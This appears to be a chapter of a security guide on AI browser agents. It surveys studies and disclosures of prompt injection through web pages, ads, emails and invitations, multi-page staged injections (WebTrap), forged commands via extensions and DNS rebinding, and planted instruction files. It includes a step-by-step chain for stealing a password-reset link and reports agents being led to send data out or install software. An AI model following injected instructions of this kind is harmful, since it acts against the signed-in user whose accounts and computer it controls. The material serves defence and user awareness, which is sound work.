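Amazon can block agents without waiting for a verdict. In September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that Muse users who tried to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorized agent's continued access violated conditions they had accepted. Amazon also complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says the agent can't see passwords or payment methods.

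The supplier in the expense task could take the same position as Amazon. Before connecting an agent, the user should check whether the portal's terms forbid automated access, and ask their employer whether an agent may use the expenses system.

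## Attacks through the content of web pages

Even if the employer and the supplier both allow the agent, neither controls everything it reads. The supplier's portal may display messages from other customers, the user's mailbox accepts mail from anyone who knows the address, and many public sites carry advertisements that the site owners have never seen. An attacker who can put text in any of these places may be able to direct an agent that is signed in as the user.

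### How text becomes an action

Suppose the user asks the agent to look through the portal's messages for a corrected invoice. One message comes from an attacker who has opened a customer account. A successful attack could then run as follows:

1. The agent opens the messages, and the software around the model turns the page into a snapshot or screenshot that includes the attacker's text.
2. The software sends this to the model along with the user's request.
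3. The model mistakes the attacker's text for part of its task and returns an action, such as opening the user's webmail in a new tab.
4. The browser opens the webmail and attaches the session cookie, so the mail service returns the user's inbox.
5. The next snapshot puts the inbox in front of the model, which picks out what the attacker wants, such as a password-reset link.
6. The agent delivers it by filling in a form on the attacker's site, replying to the message in the portal, or opening a web address that has the information written into it.

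An attacker needs fewer steps to make the agent take an action than to obtain information. For example, the agent could go straight to the expenses system and change the bank account that receives the user's reimbursements.

The same-origin policy doesn't stop any of this. It restricts the code in web pages, and the attacker's message contains no code. The agent opens and reads the webmail as the user could. The last step is an ordinary request to another site, which the policy generally allows.

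The attack therefore depends mainly on whether the model recognises the text as foreign in step 3. In a post about defending Atlas, OpenAI explains that the attacker targets the agent instead of deceiving the person or exploiting a flaw in the browser.

Email is convenient for attackers because they need only an address. By buying advertisements, they can also place content on a site they have no access to. *AdInject* (2025) tested this with pop-up advertisements. On tasks from OSWorld, the attack often succeeded more than 80% of the time against a simple agent using GPT-4o, and mostly 40–70% of the time against Claude 3.5 and 3.7. It succeeded about 20–25% of the time against UI-TARS, a model built for operating computers. All of these models are old, so the results show that advertisements can carry an attack, but not how often one would work today.

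Attackers can also use a program to refine their instructions over many rounds, which *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) distinguishes from writing them by hand. One such program, WebInject, makes calculated changes to a page's appearance until an agent that reads screenshots takes the action the attacker has chosen. It needs access to the model's internal workings, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their main models. Other methods start with several drafts and keep revising them, using only the model's responses. A model that resists a fixed list of handwritten attacks may therefore still fail against an attacker who adapts.

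### Older web attacks in a new form

Web developers have dealt with similar attacks for decades. In cross-site scripting, or XSS, an attacker gets a script into another site's page, and the browser runs it as if it were the site's own. In cross-site request forgery, or CSRF, an attacker misuses a signed-in user's session. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how the firm got much the same results by attacking the agents in several agentic browsers. It doesn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure with the firm.

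| What the attacker supplied | What the agent did | Older equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A public document or a PDF | Gave the user false information | Reflected XSS, which reaches the victim through a link |
| A public document | Sent details of the user's conversation to the attacker | Reflected XSS |
| A public document | Read the user's data on another signed-in site and sent it out | CSRF |
| A direct message on Instagram | Collected contacts' names or parts of messages and sent them out | Persistent XSS, which stays on the site |

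In the Instagram case, the user had asked only for a summary of their page or of the latest message. Trail of Bits points out that any site displaying other people's content, including LinkedIn, Slack and Wikipedia, has the same weakness. The supplier's portal would have it too if customers can post there.

Another attack worked in the opposite direction, silently signing the user in to the attacker's account when the agent opened a sign-in link on a hostile page. On a payment site, the user might then enter their card details into that account, believing it was their own.

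Trail of Bits traces all these attacks to four movements of data. Outside material enters the agent's conversation, private data from a signed-in site enters it, information from the conversation is used to change something on a site or in the browser, or information leaves in a request. Each of these can be part of a legitimate task. The expense claim needs at least three, so a rule that blocked all four would also block the claim. The danger comes from combining them, particularly when hostile text and private data are in the same conversation and the agent can still send requests.

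The comparison with XSS helps explain the damage these attacks can do, but XSS has a more reliable defense. Websites largely prevent it by encoding what strangers write, so the browser displays the text without running it. No equivalent encoding reliably stops a language model from following instructions in text it has read. Restricting where the agent can send data has also proved difficult. Trail of Bits got information out through search queries, and through the lookups a computer makes to find a website's address, even when the agent could contact only approved sites.

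### The University of Washington's tests

Trail of Bits showed what an attacker could do but did not identify the exposed products. Roesner and Kohlbrenner compared seven named products in late January and early February 2026. They built test pages on two domains and manually gave each agent the same kinds of request. Some pages contained a frame, a page embedded in another page, as advertisements often are.

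The table gives their main results. The last column shows what happened when the researchers asked an agent to follow a page's instructions. The study refers to Claude in Chrome as "Claude for Chrome".

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads hidden passwords as the user types them | Types into pages for the user | Followed the page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
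| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if signed in | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
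| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

The products follow no common rule. Copilot could read every open tab but no frames, while Comet could read frames but not tabs from other sites. A "No" means only that the agent didn't do something in the tests. In some products the software makes it impossible, but in others the model may have refused and might comply with a differently worded request.

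Roesner and Kohlbrenner stole data across sites through Atlas in Agent Mode. A hostile page contained a frame from another site. When the user asked for a summary, the agent also read the frame, followed the page's instructions and typed the summary into a form, which automatically sent it to the attacker. They also made the attack work in reverse, with a hostile frame stealing data from the page around it.

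The second version is the greater danger in practice. A hostile page can steal from a bank's page loaded in a frame only if the bank lets other sites embed the page and the browser sends the bank's cookies with the request. Most sensitive sites prevent at least one of these. A hostile advertisement needs neither, because the user has already opened the targeted page.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet met the same preconditions, since each could read across sites and type the results into a page. The researchers' simple injections failed because the models refused to follow them, and this refusal was the main thing preventing the theft. The researchers didn't try to develop stronger injections, so the study doesn't show how much effort a successful attack would take.

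Claude in Chrome stood out because it could also run JavaScript in any page or frame. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested this with a harmless change to a frame's background colour, but an attacker who controlled the agent could run other code in the same way. On the study's website, the researchers particularly caution against this product and attribute its power to its design as an extension. They didn't test Playwright's extension, but it gives an agent a similar ability through Chrome's debugger, so the warning probably applies to a shared tab too.

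The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. OpenAI also declined it, because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. That objection is partly fair, since an agent asked to follow a page's instructions is easier to mislead than one asked to summarize it. But it doesn't address the finding that the agent could carry data between sites once an injection worked.

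OpenAI has since retired Atlas, and the other products have had ten months of updates, so any "Yes" or "No" in the table may be out of date. A user can run the same kind of check with two harmless pages of their own.

The study also found a risk that exists even if the model doesn't follow any instructions on a malicious page. Some products combine information from different sites in one memory. Suppose an agent visits a fake bank page with a false telephone number and correctly identifies it as a fraud. If the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, the agent may find the false one in its memory with no record of where it came from. Roesner and Kohlbrenner saw early signs of this when ChatGPT mixed up which tab information came from.

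### Forged instructions and injected ones

Chrome has a second barrier between websites, called site isolation, which runs each site in a separate process. An attacker who exploits a browser flaw to take over the process displaying one page still can't reach the user's bank in another. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum et al., 2026) examines whether this protection holds when the browser contains an agent. The researchers, most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, studied two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions, including Nanobrowser and Sider.

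In all nine products, a trusted part receives the user's instructions and communicates with the model, and it exchanges messages with the separate processes that display web pages. In the first attack, a hostile page exploits a browser flaw to take over its own process, then sends the trusted part a forged message that looks like an instruction from the user. The agent carries out that instruction on any site it can reach. An attacker would normally need a second flaw to escape from the process, but here the agent acts outside it on the attacker's behalf.

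This attack worked on every product except WebPilot, which only reads and summarises pages. A second attack, which used the same access to read what the products had stored, worked on all nine. Depending on the product, the researchers obtained chat histories, email addresses or secret keys for paid access to a model. In one demonstration they used BrowserOS to extract the abstract of an unpublished paper from a conference's submission site.

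Both attacks first require a flaw in the browser. Lee and colleagues used known flaws in an old version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, so a user with an up-to-date browser is much safer. But from 2023 to 2025, researchers disclosed an average of at least one new flaw every two months that an attacker could use this way. Trail of Bits also found that many agentic browsers ran on versions of Chromium that were weeks or months behind on security updates.

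Lee and colleagues also tried ordinary prompt injection, which needs no browser flaw. They placed hostile text on the websites used in 100 benchmark tasks. Its only goal was to make the agent open a particular address. The attack succeeded 89% of the time against BrowserOS and 52% against Nanobrowser. When they added a second model to check each action and kept page content away from BrowserOS's planner, the attack's success rate fell to 0% for both. The completion rate for legitimate tasks fell from 20% to 14% for BrowserOS and rose from 27% to 29% for Nanobrowser.

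These agents were weak, as their task scores show, and the attack was small. Every injection that required several actions in a row failed. If such injections also failed against agents in general, a user could worry less about the long chain from a portal message to a stolen reset link.

### Attacks that finish the user's task as well

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) got around that difficulty in *WebTrap* by dividing the attack among three pages along the agent's likely route. They did this because, in a pilot test, an agent often followed an injected instruction to take one extra step but was less likely to follow one that asked for several. The agent also usually returned to the user's task afterwards.

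In the first text, the attacker suggests a detour that seems to help with the task. In the second, the attacker presents their goal as something the agent must finish before it can continue. In the third, the attacker asks for the harmful action itself and then tells the agent to return to the user's task. Each request is small and fits the page it appears on, and the first two contain nothing that a model would obviously refuse.

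The researchers built simulated websites with attack goals from GitLab, a service for storing code, and Reddit. The agent used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an open model from 2025. On the longest tasks, the full attack succeeded in 16 of 24 GitLab cases (67%) and 14 of 18 Reddit cases (78%). These samples are small, so the percentages are rough estimates. The best older attack was not far behind on the GitLab tasks, at 58%.

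WebTrap's bigger advantage was in hiding the attack. In 47.62% of runs on long tasks, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's, compared with 17.46% for the best alternative. With an expense claim, the user would find a correct claim with the right receipt and have no reason to suspect that the agent had also set up a forwarding address in their mailbox.

Attacks succeeded more often on longer tasks, rising from about 55% on short ones to 71% on long ones. In separate tests, as the agent's history grew, it became more likely to continue on whatever path it was on, and more likely to doubt a correct path. Giving an agent several short tasks instead of one long one may therefore be safer, although the researchers didn't test this directly.

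Filtering suspicious passages out of each page reduced the attack's success rate on the GitLab tasks to 4.17%. But the filter also removed text the agent needed, and the agent completed only 50–58% of the user's tasks, compared with 75% under attack without the filter.

To succeed, the attacker must be able to write on three pages of the same site, guess the general kind of task and rely on a user who checks only the result. The simulated sites were also simpler than real ones. With seven other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, the agent took at least one step towards the attacker's goal in 29% or more of the runs, but getting an agent to take one step is much easier than getting it to complete the goal. Liu and colleagues name none of the strongest models now available, and success rates against those models are far lower.

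### How often attacks succeed now

In the first figures for Anthropic's Chrome extension, from August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Those figures are now mostly outdated. By November, Anthropic was testing the extension against an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines many techniques known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate in that testing and describes it as still a meaningful risk.

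A system card is a developer's published report on a model's safety tests. The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports an attack success rate of zero for browser agents. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The table compares this with other results for Claude models.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
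| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's test of very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The same | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The same | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
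| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software | — | 0% |

Gray Swan is a security firm that tests AI models. The VentureBeat report behind the Opus 4.6 figures also gives a 0% attack success rate for the same model in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts with no safeguards. The setting can matter as much as the model. Anyone who wants an agent to work in a browser should look for results from browser tests and check how many attempts the attacker had.

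Zero out of 129 is an excellent result, but it doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. If each scenario is an independent trial, a model that failed 2.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 129. The test also covers Anthropic's own software, so someone who connects Opus 5 to a tab through Playwright gets the model's resistance but may not get the additional filters in Anthropic's extension. The result also applies only to the model tested, and Anthropic released its newest, Claude Fable 5.2, in November.

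OpenAI's newer models have improved too, and the company describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol". That is good news for people who use the ChatGPT extension, but the comparison doesn't show how often an attack will work. Attacks on a browser agent come through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that more attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 by this route than directly through the chat, where few worked.

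The available comparison for Google's models is too old to use in judging Gemini 4. When The Decoder reported the Opus 4.5 results, it noted that models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92% in the same test.

### What a small rate means over time

A user who keeps an agent for years may meet many attacks. If each one succeeds with probability *p*, the agent resists it with probability 1 − *p*. It resists *n* independent attacks with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

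1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Success rate per attack | 10 attacks | 50 attacks | 500 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

Reducing the rate to a tenth allows the user to meet about ten times as many attacks for the same overall risk.

Here *n* is the number of hostile encounters, not the number of pages an agent opens. If, for illustration, one page in 1,000 contained a serious attack, an agent would have to open about 50,000 pages to encounter 50 attacks. At 100 pages a day, that would take 500 days. An agent that opens ten pages for a monthly expense claim would need more than 400 years. But an attacker could send a chosen target 50 hostile emails in a week.

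The formula also assumes that attacks are independent, which real ones aren't. In Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 4.7% for one attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some situations seem to be much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed many times in one situation will probably fail there again.

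For example, suppose an attack always works on one agent setup in a hundred and never on the others. Its average success rate is 1%. After 50 attacks, a randomly chosen user still has only a 1% chance of having been compromised, rather than the 39% expected if each attack had an independent 1% chance of success. Users with the vulnerable setup are compromised by the first attack and every one after it.

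Other kinds of dependence increase the risk. An attacker can subscribe to the same model as the victim, try thousands of versions in private and publish only one that works. The victim's first encounter could then be far more dangerous than the average rate suggests, and the same text might work on everyone who uses that model until the provider blocks it. One encounter can also prepare the next, as WebTrap's three texts do, or leave false information in the agent's memory. The formula therefore gives a sense of scale, not a prediction for a particular user.

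### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

One view is that attacks now succeed rarely enough for people to use these agents under supervision. A strong model resists nearly all the attacks in tests designed to defeat it, and most pages contain no attack. For an injection to do harm, the agent must also reach a valuable account and complete the action without being noticed. A person who watches an agent file a claim, and approves the submission, has a reasonable chance of seeing it open a mailbox it doesn't need. Few people would give up email because they sometimes fall for fraudulent messages.

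Others think that any rate above zero is too high for an account that holds money or gives access to other accounts. In the University of Washington's announcement of the study, Kohlbrenner said that "browser agents aren't ready for the public" and advised even experienced users not to rely on them to protect an email or bank account. Kohlbrenner also said the attacks somewhat resemble those used against people, but that agents still fall for tricks people wouldn't. The study's website urges caution, but the paper goes further and recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Supervising the agent protects users less than it seems to, because WebTrap often leaves them with a finished task and nothing obviously wrong.

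The first view has become stronger since the Washington tests. An overall risk of 5% might be tolerable if the worst result is a false $186.40 claim that the employer can reverse, because the average loss would be about $9. For a bank account holding $20,000, the same risk would mean an average loss of about $1,000, and any actual loss would come all at once. The loss from a compromised mailbox is harder to estimate because a mailbox can be used to reset the passwords of so many other accounts. The stricter view is still better for those two accounts, particularly as an agent doesn't need either to file an expense claim.

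## Attacks on the connection itself and on the computer behind the browser

Anthropic's test of 129 browser scenarios measured how well a model resists hostile text on a page. That resistance matters much less if an attacker can send commands through the channel that normally carries the user's, because the commands then appear to come from the user. Other attacks use the agent to get out of the browser, so someone who only meant to let it file an expense claim could end up with an attacker's program running on their computer.

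### Why a web page can reach a program on your computer

A program that listens on localhost accepts connections from other programs on the same computer, including the browser. A script on a hostile web page can therefore send requests to the local program. These requests come from the user's own machine, so the program can't tell from their address that they are hostile. Many developers have treated localhost as sufficient protection because they assumed that, if strangers on the internet can't connect directly, any connection must come from the user.

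The same-origin policy stops the page from reading the program's replies, but not from sending it requests. The policy doesn't restrict WebSockets in the same way, so a local program that uses them has to reject connections from unwanted sites itself. It can check the Origin header, which the browser sets to identify the site making the connection.

DNS rebinding gets around the ban on reading replies. DNS translates a website's name into the numerical address of a computer, and the name's owner chooses the address. In a rebinding attack, the hostile site's name first points to the attacker's server, which delivers the page, and later to the user's own computer. Because the browser identifies an origin by name and not by numerical address, it treats the local program as part of the hostile site and lets the page read the program's replies. The requests still carry the hostile site's name,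 so a local program that checks the name can refuse them.

Versions of Playwright's MCP server before 0.0.40 didn't validate the Origin header, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-9611 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. A hostile page could use DNS rebinding to call the server's tools for opening pages and clicking. If the server controlled a browser signed in to the expenses system, an attacker might have been able to submit a claim without involving the model.

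VulnCheck's *Microsoft Playwright MCP Server < 0.0.40 DNS Rebinding* credits the discovery to Jonathan Leitschuh and rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. The attacker needs no account or password, and the victim only has to visit the attacker's page. VulnCheck's rating is based on the assumption that the attacker learns little private information and mainly disrupts the server. That assumption seems reasonable for a fresh test browser, but it seems to understate the risk for a browser signed in to a mailbox.

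Anyone using the Playwright settings given earlier was less exposed than this suggests. With those settings, the agent program starts the server and exchanges messages with it directly, and the server opens a port only if the user adds an option for one. The settings also request the latest version, and the flaw has been fixed since version 0.0.40. A user whose settings name an older version still has the flaw until they change the version number. The relay for Microsoft's extension listens for connections separately and has its own check.

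### AutoJack: opening a page was enough

An agent that browses the web from the same computer gives attackers another way to reach that computer. In June, Microsoft (2026) described one such attack, called AutoJack. Its researchers found it in AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's prototype tool for building and testing groups of agents. If an agent on a developer's computer opened a hostile page, the page could start a program of the attacker's choice on that computer.

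AutoJack combined three weaknesses in AutoGen Studio. First, AutoGen Studio relied on a list of local addresses to decide which connections to accept. Second, its sign-in system didn't cover the part that manages MCP servers. The designers expected that part to do its own checking, but it did none. Third, a caller could tell AutoGen Studio which program to start as an MCP server, and it would start that program even if it wasn't an MCP server.

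To test the attack, the researchers built a small agent that summarises web pages and gave it the address of a hostile page. Within seconds, Calculator opened on the desktop. Security researchers often use Calculator as a harmless stand-in for malware.

The agent only had to open the page, and the page's own script carried out the attack. This didn't depend on the model following any instructions it read, so even complete resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented it. A person watching the agent would have seen it do exactly what they had asked.

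Microsoft doesn't fully explain how the script passed the address check. It says the script passed because the agent's browser was running on the same machine, but a browser normally reports the site a script came from, wherever the browser runs. The other two weaknesses don't depend on that explanation.

AutoGen Studio's maintainers now store the start command on the server, so a caller can't supply it through the connection, and they require the normal sign-in for MCP requests. Very few people were exposed, because the flawed code never reached PyPI, the site most people use to install Python programs. It affected only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its source code before the fix.

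The flaw matters less than Microsoft's broader conclusion that "localhost stops being a trust boundary" when an agent can both browse the open web and communicate with powerful local programs. A developer may have several such programs, such as a database panel or a code runner, while an office worker who files expense claims may have none.

### Other extensions in the same browser

A hostile extension can also give an agent orders. The company Forever Security demonstrated this on five products with an attack it calls BragJack, reported in The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (September 2026).

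In each product, the component that sees pages and acts on them accepts commands from only one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome's assistant or perplexity.ai for Comet's. An ordinary extension can't command that component directly, but Forever Security's extension inserted its own code into the trusted page and issued commands from there. It needed two common permissions, to change web pages and to change the browser's network traffic.

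| Product | What the extension could do | Fix | Reward paid to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Read local files and profile data, take screenshots, switch on the camera and microphone | January 2026, in version 143.0.7499.192 | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Control the agent, read local files, profile data and browsing history, take screenshots | Not confirmed | $7,000 |
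| Microsoft Edge | Control the agent | 2 July 2026, in version 150.0.4078.48 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | Not confirmed | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | Not confirmed | $600 |

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, helped Google fix the Chrome flaw and also dates the fix to early January. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated that flaw 8.8 out of 10, while the one in Edge received 4.2. The results for the other three products come only from Forever Security, but each vendor paid a reward, which suggests it took the report seriously.

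Forever Security calls the underlying technique prompt forcing (Trent, 2026, *Security Check-in Quick Hits*). Unlike in a prompt injection, the agent receives a complete instruction through the proper channel and is wrong only about who sent it. In one demonstration, the extension made an agent summarise the user's emails and send the summary out.

The attack works only if the user already has a malicious extension, and The Hacker News reports that nobody had seen it used outside the researchers' demonstrations. A malicious extension can do a lot of damage without an agent, since it can read and change the signed-in pages it has permission to reach. An agent also lets the extension work across sites and, in Chrome and Comet, gave it access to files it couldn't otherwise have read.

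Malicious extensions are common enough to make this a practical concern. *CRXfiltrate* (2026), by the security company 7AI, lists a family of 48 extensions for Chrome, Edge and Firefox that remove two security headers from every site the user visits and run code from the attacker's server in signed-in tabs. BragJack requires nearly the same access. Popular extensions can also be unsafe. According to The Hacker News, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, which had about 1.6 million installations, in July after researchers found a hidden data collector in it.

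Claude in Chrome has had related flaws before. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension* reported one that let any other extension take over the user's agent. Another appeared in July, when *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days. The July flaw exposed anyone who also had an extension with access to claude.ai. In the default mode, the forged task ran only if the user clicked to approve it. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", it ran without any prompt. A user in the default mode who saw a request to open their mailbox during an expense claim could have refused it.

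Programs outside the browser may also be able to reach the agent. Hand (2026) found, in *How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension*, that a local channel to Claude's extension on a Windows computer was open to the "Everyone" group. That group includes the computer's other accounts, so on a shared machine one person's program might have been able to reach another person's signed-in browser.

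A user trying to connect an agent can install an attacker's tool by mistake. Unit 42 found that an extension named "Chrome MCP Server - AI Browser Control" was a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the victim's system. The name matches what someone would search for after reading that an agent can control their tabs through an MCP server.

### Claude Dispatch: from a web page to another computer

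Companies increasingly connect their assistants across devices. Claude Dispatch, for example, lets a user send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, whose agent can use local files and run commands. Someone on a train could ask the agent to find a receipt on their office computer and attach it to an expense claim.

On 4 November 2026, Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, described in *ThisBash Escape* how an attacker could use the same route. He had found that Dispatch accepted instructions from any ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. A browser extension that could control that site could therefore instruct the desktop agent as though it were the user.

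The demonstration used four handwritten prompts and a program that pressed the "Allow" buttons on the web page. When asked to install an unfamiliar package, Claude reasonably hesitated, but it had no one to consult except the attackers. They sent a reassuring message in the user's name, and Claude installed the package, which opened Calculator on the desktop.

The extension and the desktop could also be on different computers. If an employee signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop and has a malicious extension in their browser at home, the extension could run commands on the laptop, which may hold the employer's source code and access keys. The employer wouldn't find this extension even by vetting every extension on the laptop.

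Weizman reported the flaw to Anthropic on 14 May 2026. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. In a post published a few days after that target date, Weizman wrote that the retirement was still under way and that the flaw could be exploited until it was complete, so anyone who has used Dispatch should check whether it still works in their account.

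Weizman argues that retiring one feature leaves the main weakness in place, because Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions also let a web page direct an agent on the user's computer and are open to the same attack. Forever Security sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in presenting the danger as widespread. These features are also meant to let people control a computer remotely, so they have to accept remote instructions. But they can do that without treating a signed-in web page as sufficient permission to install software. Anthropic could require the user to confirm risky commands on a separate device, such as a phone, where a browser extension couldn't approve them. The user would lose some convenience, but much less than if the feature were removed.

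### PleaseFix: from an email or invitation to the computer

An attacker can also reach local programs through ordinary prompt injection, without a malicious extension or a flaw in the connection, as the security research group Zenity Labs showed. In March 2026 it published PleaseFix, a set of weaknesses in Perplexity's Comet and other agentic browsers. CyberBivash (2026) reports that, before a patch stopped this, an attacker could hide instructions in a legitimate calendar invitation and make the browser's agent act against its user. Stav Cohen, a researcher at Zenity, wrote that the attacks exploit how these agents work rather than a bug in any one application, so a patch for calendar invitations may leave other routes open.

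Zenity presented results for five products at the Black Hat security conference in August. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* lists them as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The attacker needed only an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, and the victim didn't have to click anything.

PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* describes two of the demonstrations, in which a comment on social media redirected Atlas and a crafted email did something similar to Claude in Chrome. Across the research, the agents sent phishing messages, shared files, extracted data from email, changed where purchases would go and intercepted account resets. They did this in sessions already signed in to services such as Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and Amazon.

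A password manager offers little protection against an intercepted reset, however securely it stores the old password.

Some of the demonstrations also reached services on localhost. The Origin header check that Microsoft added to Playwright's server wouldn't stop this in general, because it is meant to catch requests from another site. An agent can open a local page directly, as the user would by typing its address, so the request looks like an ordinary visit. If a database's control panel has no password, the agent can read the records and possibly delete them.

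These demonstrations show what is possible but not how often an attack would work. Zenity told vendors about individual problems from late 2025 onward, so some of the results may come from models now several versions old. Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5, published a month before the conference, recorded no successful attack in a browser. Both results could be right, because a skilled team working on one product may find an approach that a fixed set of scenarios doesn't include. Atlas no longer exists, and it is unclear how many of the attacks still work on the other four products.

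Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, told Forkast that agentic browsers are "trading away decades of hard-won security engineering for convenience". His criticism fits the same-origin policy, which these products let the agent bypass, but it is less fair to vendors that have added other defences, such as approval boxes. Users also clearly value the convenience.

A website can also leave instructions on the computer for an agent to find later. Coding assistants such as Codex and Claude Code automatically follow an instructions file in whatever folder they open. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how websites can place such a file in a visitor's Downloads folder without the visitor clicking anything. The company found this happening on a customer's computer, so attackers are already trying it.

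A user might make Downloads the agent's workspace so that Playwright can upload invoices saved there. The assistant could then read the attacker's file in that folder as instructions from the user, which is another reason to copy the invoices into a separate workspace instead.

### What each component accepted as proof

Apart from Zenity's attacks and the planted file, where the agent wrongly obeyed something it had read, these cases share a cause. A component had to decide whether an order came from the user, and it relied on a sign that someone else could produce:

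| Component | What it accepted | Who else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Playwright's MCP server before 0.0.40 | A connection to its port on the user's computer | A hostile website, through DNS rebinding |
| AutoGen Studio during development | A connection from the same computer | A page that a local agent had opened |
| The five assistants in BragJack | A command from the vendor's own web page | An extension that had altered the page |
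| Claude Dispatch | A signed-in session on claude.ai | An extension that could control the site |

In Zenity's attacks, this mistake happens one step later. The agent first treats an attacker's text as an instruction, and a local service then treats the agent's visit as the user's.

A local address shows where a request came from, and a session cookie shows which account it belongs to, but neither shows that the user wanted the action. To confirm that, the component needs to require a step only the user can perform. An "Allow" button on a web page isn't enough, as the Dispatch demonstration showed. Chrome's dialog for remote debugging is stronger because the browser displays it outside the page, where an extension that can only alter pages can't click it. The token for Playwright's extension removes this protection, since any program that has copied it can connect without the user's approval.

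Better proof usually requires the user to click, which people who run an agent many times a day will want to avoid. A sensible compromise is to require the click for connecting an agent, installing software or sending money, but not for reading a page the user has already shared.

### Signs of exposure you can check

The following signs don't mean that anyone has attacked the computer, only that one of these attacks might work there.

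1. Find the line for Playwright's server in the agent program's settings. A version number below 0.0.40 after `@playwright/mcp@` means that the server has the rebinding flaw. A `--port` option means that it accepts connections through a port.
2. List the programs that are listening for connections. On a Mac or Linux computer, `lsof -nP -iTCP -sTCP:LISTEN` does this. On Windows, `netstat -ano` does, and the relevant lines contain the word "LISTENING". An entry beginning with `127.0.0.1` accepts connections only from the same computer, which includes any agent running there. One beginning with `0.0.0.0` or `*` may also accept them from other devices on the network. Open any local control panel in the list and see whether it asks for a password.
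3. Check the browser's version. Chrome before 143.0.7499.192 and Edge before 150.0.4078.48 still have the BragJack flaws. A browser that has been open for weeks may have downloaded an update without installing it.
4. Open `chrome://extensions` and look at the details of each extension. The ones that matter most can read and change data on all websites, or on the assistant's own site, such as claude.ai. An ad blocker may need this access, but a colour picker probably doesn't. The trojan that Unit 42 found has the ID `fpeabamapgecnidibdmjoepaiehokgda`, which is a safer way to recognise it than its name.
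5. In Claude in Chrome, see whether "Act without asking" is on. If it is, a forged order may run without a prompt.
6. List every computer where Claude Desktop is signed in, and check whether Dispatch, Remote Control or Cowork sessions can reach it. A personal account on a work laptop deserves particular attention, because a browser at home may be able to give that laptop orders.
7. Look in the Downloads folder, and in any folder the agent uses, for instruction files that you didn't put there. Claude Code looks for `CLAUDE.md` and Codex for `AGENTS.md`. Open an unfamiliar one in a plain text editor, since asking the assistant what it contains could lead the assistant to follow it.

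## Limiting the access before a session starts

Before a session, the user can limit the damage a successful attack could do, mainly by choosing which accounts the agent's browser is signed in to and which computer the agent's software runs on. These limits matter because updating the browser and removing suspicious extensions protects only against known weaknesses.

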